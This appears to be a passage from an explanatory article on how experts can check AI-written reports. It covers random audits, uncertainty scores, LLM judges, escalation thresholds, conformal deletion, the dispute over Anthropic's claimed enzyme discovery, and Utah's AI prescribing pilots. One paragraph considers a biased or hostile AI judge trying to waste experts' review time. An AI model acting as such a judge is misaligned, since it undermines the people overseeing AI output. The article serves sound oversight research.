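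GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, so "Hospitals should switch" needs its own justification even if a later trial raises that certainty to high.

The ratings are still judgements, but the fixed list of reasons makes them more consistent. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) found that agreement between two raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.3 when they rated evidence on general impression and about 0.7 when they used GRADE. A critic can attack a specific step in either a safety case or a GRADE table. GRADE has the advantage that raters judge how certain the evidence is, whereas people writing a safety case are usually trying to show that something is safe, so they can more easily repeat the Nimrod team's mistake.

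### Is the result new?

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced in September that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours collecting more than 200,000 examples of a type of enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 written reports. One report described an enzyme known from earlier studies, a partner gene, and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats resembling part of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

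The claims in the announcement need different checks. Anyone with the DNA sequences can confirm that the repeats exist. Finding out whether they do anything takes laboratory experiments, in which Anthropic's scientists found that a virus copies the repeats into short RNA molecules when it infects bacteria. Nobody knows what the system is for, and there is no evidence that it edits genes. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that some biologists object to the word "discovery" because working out what a strange pattern does is often the hard part.

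The claim that the finding was new came into doubt within days. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had described the same patterns in unpublished work, including dissertation drafts stored in a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more plausible that human direction and earlier knowledge played a larger part than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

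A literature search could not have found Mestre's drafts. Outsiders still can't compare the two findings, but a neutral biologist could if Mestre shared dated files. That would probably settle who saw the pattern first. Determining how the agents found it would require Anthropic's prompts and the agents' logs. If the two groups found the pattern independently, that makes it more credible.

Anthropic could have made a narrower claim, such as "we searched these databases on this date and found no published description of the array". Anyone could check that by repeating the search, and Mestre's unpublished drafts wouldn't contradict it.

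## How should scarce expert checks be spent, and what can they guarantee?

Since few organisations can pay an expert to check every claim in a long report, most will have the expert check some claims and rely on a model for the rest. But a long text needs a very low error rate. If each of 200 claims is 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

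0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

For a report to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, only about one claim in 3,900 could be wrong. Errors often cluster, for example when a model misreads one table and then writes ten claims from it. Clustering leaves more reports free of errors, but the average is still two errors per report, so the reports that do have errors contain more of them.

### Random audits

Suppose an expert checks 60 claims drawn at random from a hospital's AI-written briefings and finds no errors. If 5% of all the claims were wrong, a sample that clean would be unlikely:

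0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

So the expert can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For n claims without an error, the exact limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 4.9% for 60 claims. A handy approximation is 3/n. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 claims without an error, and a single error among the 60 raises it from 4.9% to 7.7%.

This works regardless of the subject or how the model wrote the text, but the expert has to choose the claims at random, and the result applies only to the system that produced them. It also assumes that the expert notices every error in the sample. If an expert who catches only 55% of errors finds none in a sample of 60 claims, the real upper limit on the error rate is 8.9%.

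An audit like this bounds the error rate, but it counts a wrong date the same as a tenfold overdose. If one claim in a 200-claim report gives a fatal dose, an expert who checks 60 of the 200 at random has a 70% chance of missing it.

### Checking the most dangerous claims

It therefore makes sense to start by checking the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, even if they are probably right. If a claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost £1 million, the expected loss is £10,000, compared with only £200 for a claim that has a 20% chance of being wrong and would cost £1,000. In the drug B briefing, the expert should check the dose and the bleeding risk before the number of patients.

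Targeted checks give a distorted picture of the overall error rate unless the expert also samples the other claims. Suppose a program flags 20 of 200 claims as risky. The expert checks all 20 and finds five errors, then checks 36 of the other 180 at random and finds one. Each of those 36 stands for five claims, so the estimated total is

5 + 1 × 5 = 10 errors

or 5% of the report. Simply dividing the six errors by the 56 checked claims would give 11%. An expert who checked only the flagged claims would know nothing about the other 180.

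*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies this idea to showing that a new version of a model is no worse than the old one. Where the two versions give the same answer, neither can be better, so experts need to label only cases where they differ. An LLM judge can direct the experts to the most suspicious of these, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. A biased or even hostile judge can then waste the experts' time, but it can't invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the comparison, so if both versions recommend the same wrong dose, no expert will see it.

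### Which claims is the model unsure of?

Experts can also start with the claims that are most likely to be wrong. One way to find them is to ask the model the same question several times, since a model that is making up a detail will often make up a different one each time. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many versions of this method. The simplest splits the first answer into claims and scores each claim s by how strongly the other m answers entail it:

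c(s) = [p(answer 1 entails s) + … + p(answer m entails s)] / m

If nine of ten further answers clearly state that the trial had 1,200 patients and the tenth doesn't mention it, that claim scores about 0.9. If only three give a 30% reduction in strokes, that claim scores about 0.3 and should go to an expert first.

The researchers tested five models, all now old, on 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, graded every claim, including its own, against the relevant Wikipedia article. They measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best method for each model and subject had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, and the simple method above was always within 0.01 of the best. Scoring whole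 sentences worked less well, with a top AUROC of 0.72, and using more than five further answers hardly helped.

An AUROC of 0.80 is far from perfect but can save experts a lot of time. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of all claims were right, compared with about 90% of the more certain half. Out of every 100 claims, the less certain 50 contained about 23 of the 28 errors. An expert who checked those 50 would see about 82% of the errors, compared with 50% for a random half.

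A more elaborate method turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question repeatedly and compares the answers. It did much worse, with a best AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65, partly because many questions have several right answers. For the claim that Marie Curie was a physicist, the question might be "What was Marie Curie's profession?", and the correct answer "chemist" would count as a disagreement.

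The scores also don't work well as probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues found that most methods were at best moderately calibrated, so a claim with a score of 0.9 isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right. *Think Through Uncertainty* trains a model to state a confidence for each claim that matches how often such claims are correct, so that a program can leave out the doubtful ones.

None of this catches a mistake that the model makes every time. If its training data contained the wrong dose, all ten further answers may repeat it, and the claim will then score close to 1. In the Gemini example, about five of the 50 more certain claims were wrong. Asking other models helps only partly, because their errors are correlated. The expert should therefore spend some time on random checks of the claims that look safest.

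### Is the judge sure of its verdict?

When an LLM judge checks the claims, an expert needs to know which of its verdicts to doubt. Many companies don't reveal the obvious signal, the probability that the judge assigned to the word "yes" or "no", and it can be useless when they do. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, found that GPT-4.1 mini gave more than 99.9% probability to nearly all of its verdicts, right or wrong, and that three Qwen3.5 models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

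VERDI instead checks the judge's written reasoning for signs of error. It calculates what share of the reasoning steps agree with the final verdict, how one-sided the verdicts on the sub-claims are, and what share of the judge's quotations appear in the source. A simple statistical model, fitted to verdicts with known labels, combines these measures with cruder signs, such as the number of words like "however" and "unclear". If a judge writes "the report gives no figure for strokes" but concludes "supported", the contradiction marks the verdict as doubtful, even if the judge gave it a probability of 99.9%.

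On three public datasets, VERDI's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.66 to 0.80 with the newer GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers, who work for the job site Indeed, also tested it on AI-written text about jobs and applicants. Across three kinds of check on that text, VERDI flagged 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts for human review, and these included 71% to 88% of the model's mistakes. The cut-off for flagging was the one that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones on this text, so results on new text will probably be somewhat worse.

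VERDI uses only the reasoning that the judge has already written, so it takes very little extra compute. But it worked poorly on one of the vaguer checks, whether a text promises too much, where GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC was 0.46. It also can't detect errors when a judge reasons consistently from a false premise.

### Passing doubtful cases upwards

Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold in a way that comes with a guarantee. A judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least λ (lambda). Otherwise it passes the case to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains and a person can decide. The user picks a tolerable rate of disagreement α and a tolerable chance δ that the guarantee fails. The method then ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

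P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

To find λ, the researchers collect human verdicts on a calibration set, usually 500 cases. For a given λ, suppose n of these cases reach the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on k of them. The method calculates a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n cases if each case has probability R of a disagreement. With k = 0 and δ = 5%, this is the same limit as in the random audit above. The method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it step by step, stopping before R⁺ exceeds α.

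For example, suppose α = 15% and δ = 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge might be confident about 200 cases and disagree with people on 20. R⁺ is then about 13%, which is below α, so the threshold can be lowered. At 0.8, the judge might be confident about 300 cases and disagree with people on 39. The observed disagreement rate is 13%, but R⁺ is about 16%, which is above α, so the method stops before reaching 0.8.

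When judges compared chatbot answers, the target was 85% agreement with people. A threshold based only on the observed agreement rate met that target in just 54% to 57% of 1,000 runs for the two stronger judges. Jung and colleagues' more cautious method met it in 91% of runs and gave a verdict on 63.2% of the cases. Its judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now very old, and GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. GPT-4 alone, judging every case, agreed with people about 78% of the time.

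The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. It held up in one test where the calibration answers and the new answers came from different chatbots, but switching from chatbot conversations to engineering reports would be a much bigger change. The guarantee covers only average agreement with people's verdicts across the confident cases, and those verdicts may be wrong.

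Strict targets require many labels. To promise 99% agreement with δ = 10%, a developer needs at least 230 confident calibration cases with no disagreements. Even 99% agreement may be too low for a claim about a drug dose.

A system can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of steps and has language models certify every step or decline. On graduate-level science questions, 56.3% of the solver's first answers were right. The system certified only 35% of its attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right. Asking the solver eight times and accepting only answers with strong agreement produced about as much text and gave 82.9% accuracy at the same coverage. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

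In a separate run of 100 problems, 88 finished without a technical error, but 52 of those never reached a judge because the system couldn't build a valid chain. An expert who receives one of these cases needs to know that the software failed, because that failure gives little evidence of whether the answer is wrong.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A system can also delete the claims it is unsure of instead of sending them to a person. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to set the confidence cut-off so that a chosen share of texts, such as 90%, contain no errors after the deletions.

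People first check every sub-claim in a set of calibration texts, and a program gives each sub-claim a confidence score. Suppose one text has five sub-claims:

| Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes |
| 0.90 | yes |
| 0.70 | no |
| 0.60 | yes |
| 0.30 | no |

The lowest safe threshold for this text is just above 0.70, because anything lower would let the false sub-claim through. The correct sub-claim at 0.60 goes too. The program finds the lowest safe threshold for each of the n calibration texts, sorts these thresholds from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position

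⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of texts allowed to contain an error and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 calibration texts and α = 10%, this is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉, so the program uses the 90th smallest threshold.

A new text has its own lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows. If the new text is like the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all 100 are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen cut-off is high enough to remove every false sub-claim. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the program then has to delete more sub-claims.

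Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, checking the answers themselves. About a quarter of the biographies were free of errors at first. Deleting around half of the sub-claims raised that to about 80%. For everyday questions, deleting about a quarter of the sub-claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%. A current model would make fewer mistakes and probably lose less text.

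The 90% is an average over all texts, so it can hide poor results on a particular subject. If 78 of 80 texts on common diseases are fully correct, but only 12 of 20 on rare diseases are, the average is still 90%. In 2024, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès proposed a refinement that accounts for the topic and can give a weaker guarantee on hard prompts instead of deleting nearly every claim.

Deletion can also make a text more misleading. If a model's confidence is high for the claim that drug B cut strokes but lower for the claim that it caused more bleeding, the program may keep the claim about the benefit and delete the one about the harm. The shorter text would count as fully correct, and so would an empty one. For a medical or policy briefing, it is usually better to keep the doubtful claims, mark them and have an expert check them first.

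### Correcting a judge's average

Sometimes an organisation only wants to know what share of its claims are right. An LLM judge can check them all cheaply, but its average may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small expert sample to correct it:

estimate = judge's average on all claims + (experts' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

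Suppose the judge accepts 93% of 10,000 claims. In a random sample of 100, it accepts 92% and the experts accept 86%, so it is too generous by about six points. The estimate is

93% + (86% − 92%) = 87%

This requires a random sample and correct expert labels, but it makes no assumption about the quality of the judge. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. With N claims for the judge and n for the experts, the variance is

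Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − expert) / n

The first term is tiny when N is 10,000. For the second, suppose that among the 100 sampled claims, the judge accepted seven that the experts rejected and rejected one that they accepted. The 95% margin of error is then about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the experts' sample alone. Without the judge, it would take about 158 expert labels to get the same margin.

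*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. In its simplest form, if a judge accepts a share t of true claims and f of false ones, and accepts a share a of all claims, the share that are true is

(a − f) / (t − f)

In the example, the judge accepted 85 of the 86 true claims in the sample and 7 of the 14 false ones, which gives 88% instead of 87%. This version works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the remaining claims. The paper's method can let these rates differ between kinds of text.

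Neither method identifies which claims are wrong. A manager who learns that 87% of 10,000 claims are right still doesn't know which 1,300 to distrust.

### How many expert labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the saving is often small. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. However many claims the judge checks, it can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

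1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example above, ρ² is about 0.39, so 100 labels can be worth at most about 164. This limit applies to every method that gives unbiased estimates from random samples and yes-or-no verdicts. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The multiplier is then at most two, so such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

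For example, suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time. At best, the judge flags all of the model's errors, which are 5% of the answers, plus another 5% that are correct. Half of its flags are false alarms, and ρ² is 0.47, so each expert label is worth at most 1.9 labels. At worst, the judge accepts everything, like the lazy checker in the first section. It still agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but ρ² is zero and the judge saves no expert labels.

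High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 95% agreement can overestimate or underestimate a model's average score by up to five points, so it could rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores were more than ten points apart.

In the experiments, the multiplier was usually below two, often far below. It was clearly higher only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Having the judge output a probability instead of yes or no helped a little.

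The limit is less severe if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the author. If it makes half as many, the multiplier can be up to four. A judge may well make fewer mistakes when checking is easier than writing, such as when it has the trial report open and only has to compare numbers. This is less likely for a causal claim or a recommendation, where the judge faces the same difficulty as the author. The limit also applies only to estimating an average, so a judge that saves few labels there may still be good at pointing experts to the errors.

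Experts in fields such as clinical text are expensive, so *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* examines how many human labels are needed to measure an LLM judge's performance and which cases people should label.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in expert checks with real patients. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review every decision after it takes effect. Beyond 500 patients, they check a weekly sample.

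If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious error, we could be 95% confident that the serious error rate was below about 3%. After 500 without one, we could be equally confident that it was below 0.6%. That is reasonable for acne creams, and limiting the pilot to them is one way to match checking to the stakes. The same result would be weak evidence of safety for more dangerous drugs. If the AI made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 prescriptions, the first 500 would have only a 5% chance of including one.

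The second stage protects patients less than the first, because by the time a physician finds a mistake, the patient may already have used the drug. The value of the third stage depends on sample size. If physicians check 20 random cases a week and an update raises the AI's error rate to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. They should probably go back to checking every case after any major update, since the earlier record comes from a different system.

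The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from the launch. Under it, the company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The contract also provides for state-vetted outside auditors, who can receive patient data without names for statistical validation.

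An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead gives the rule as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. If physicians found no errors in 250 reviews per class, the error rate in each class would be below about 1.2%. But if they reviewed only 250 in total, most might be for common blood pressure drugs, leaving little evidence about antidepressants.

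Results from the first five months suggest that the AI's decisions generally matched physicians' judgement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Utah has started an independent review. If its reviewers recheck a random sample of the renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved, they can estimate how many errors those physicians missed.
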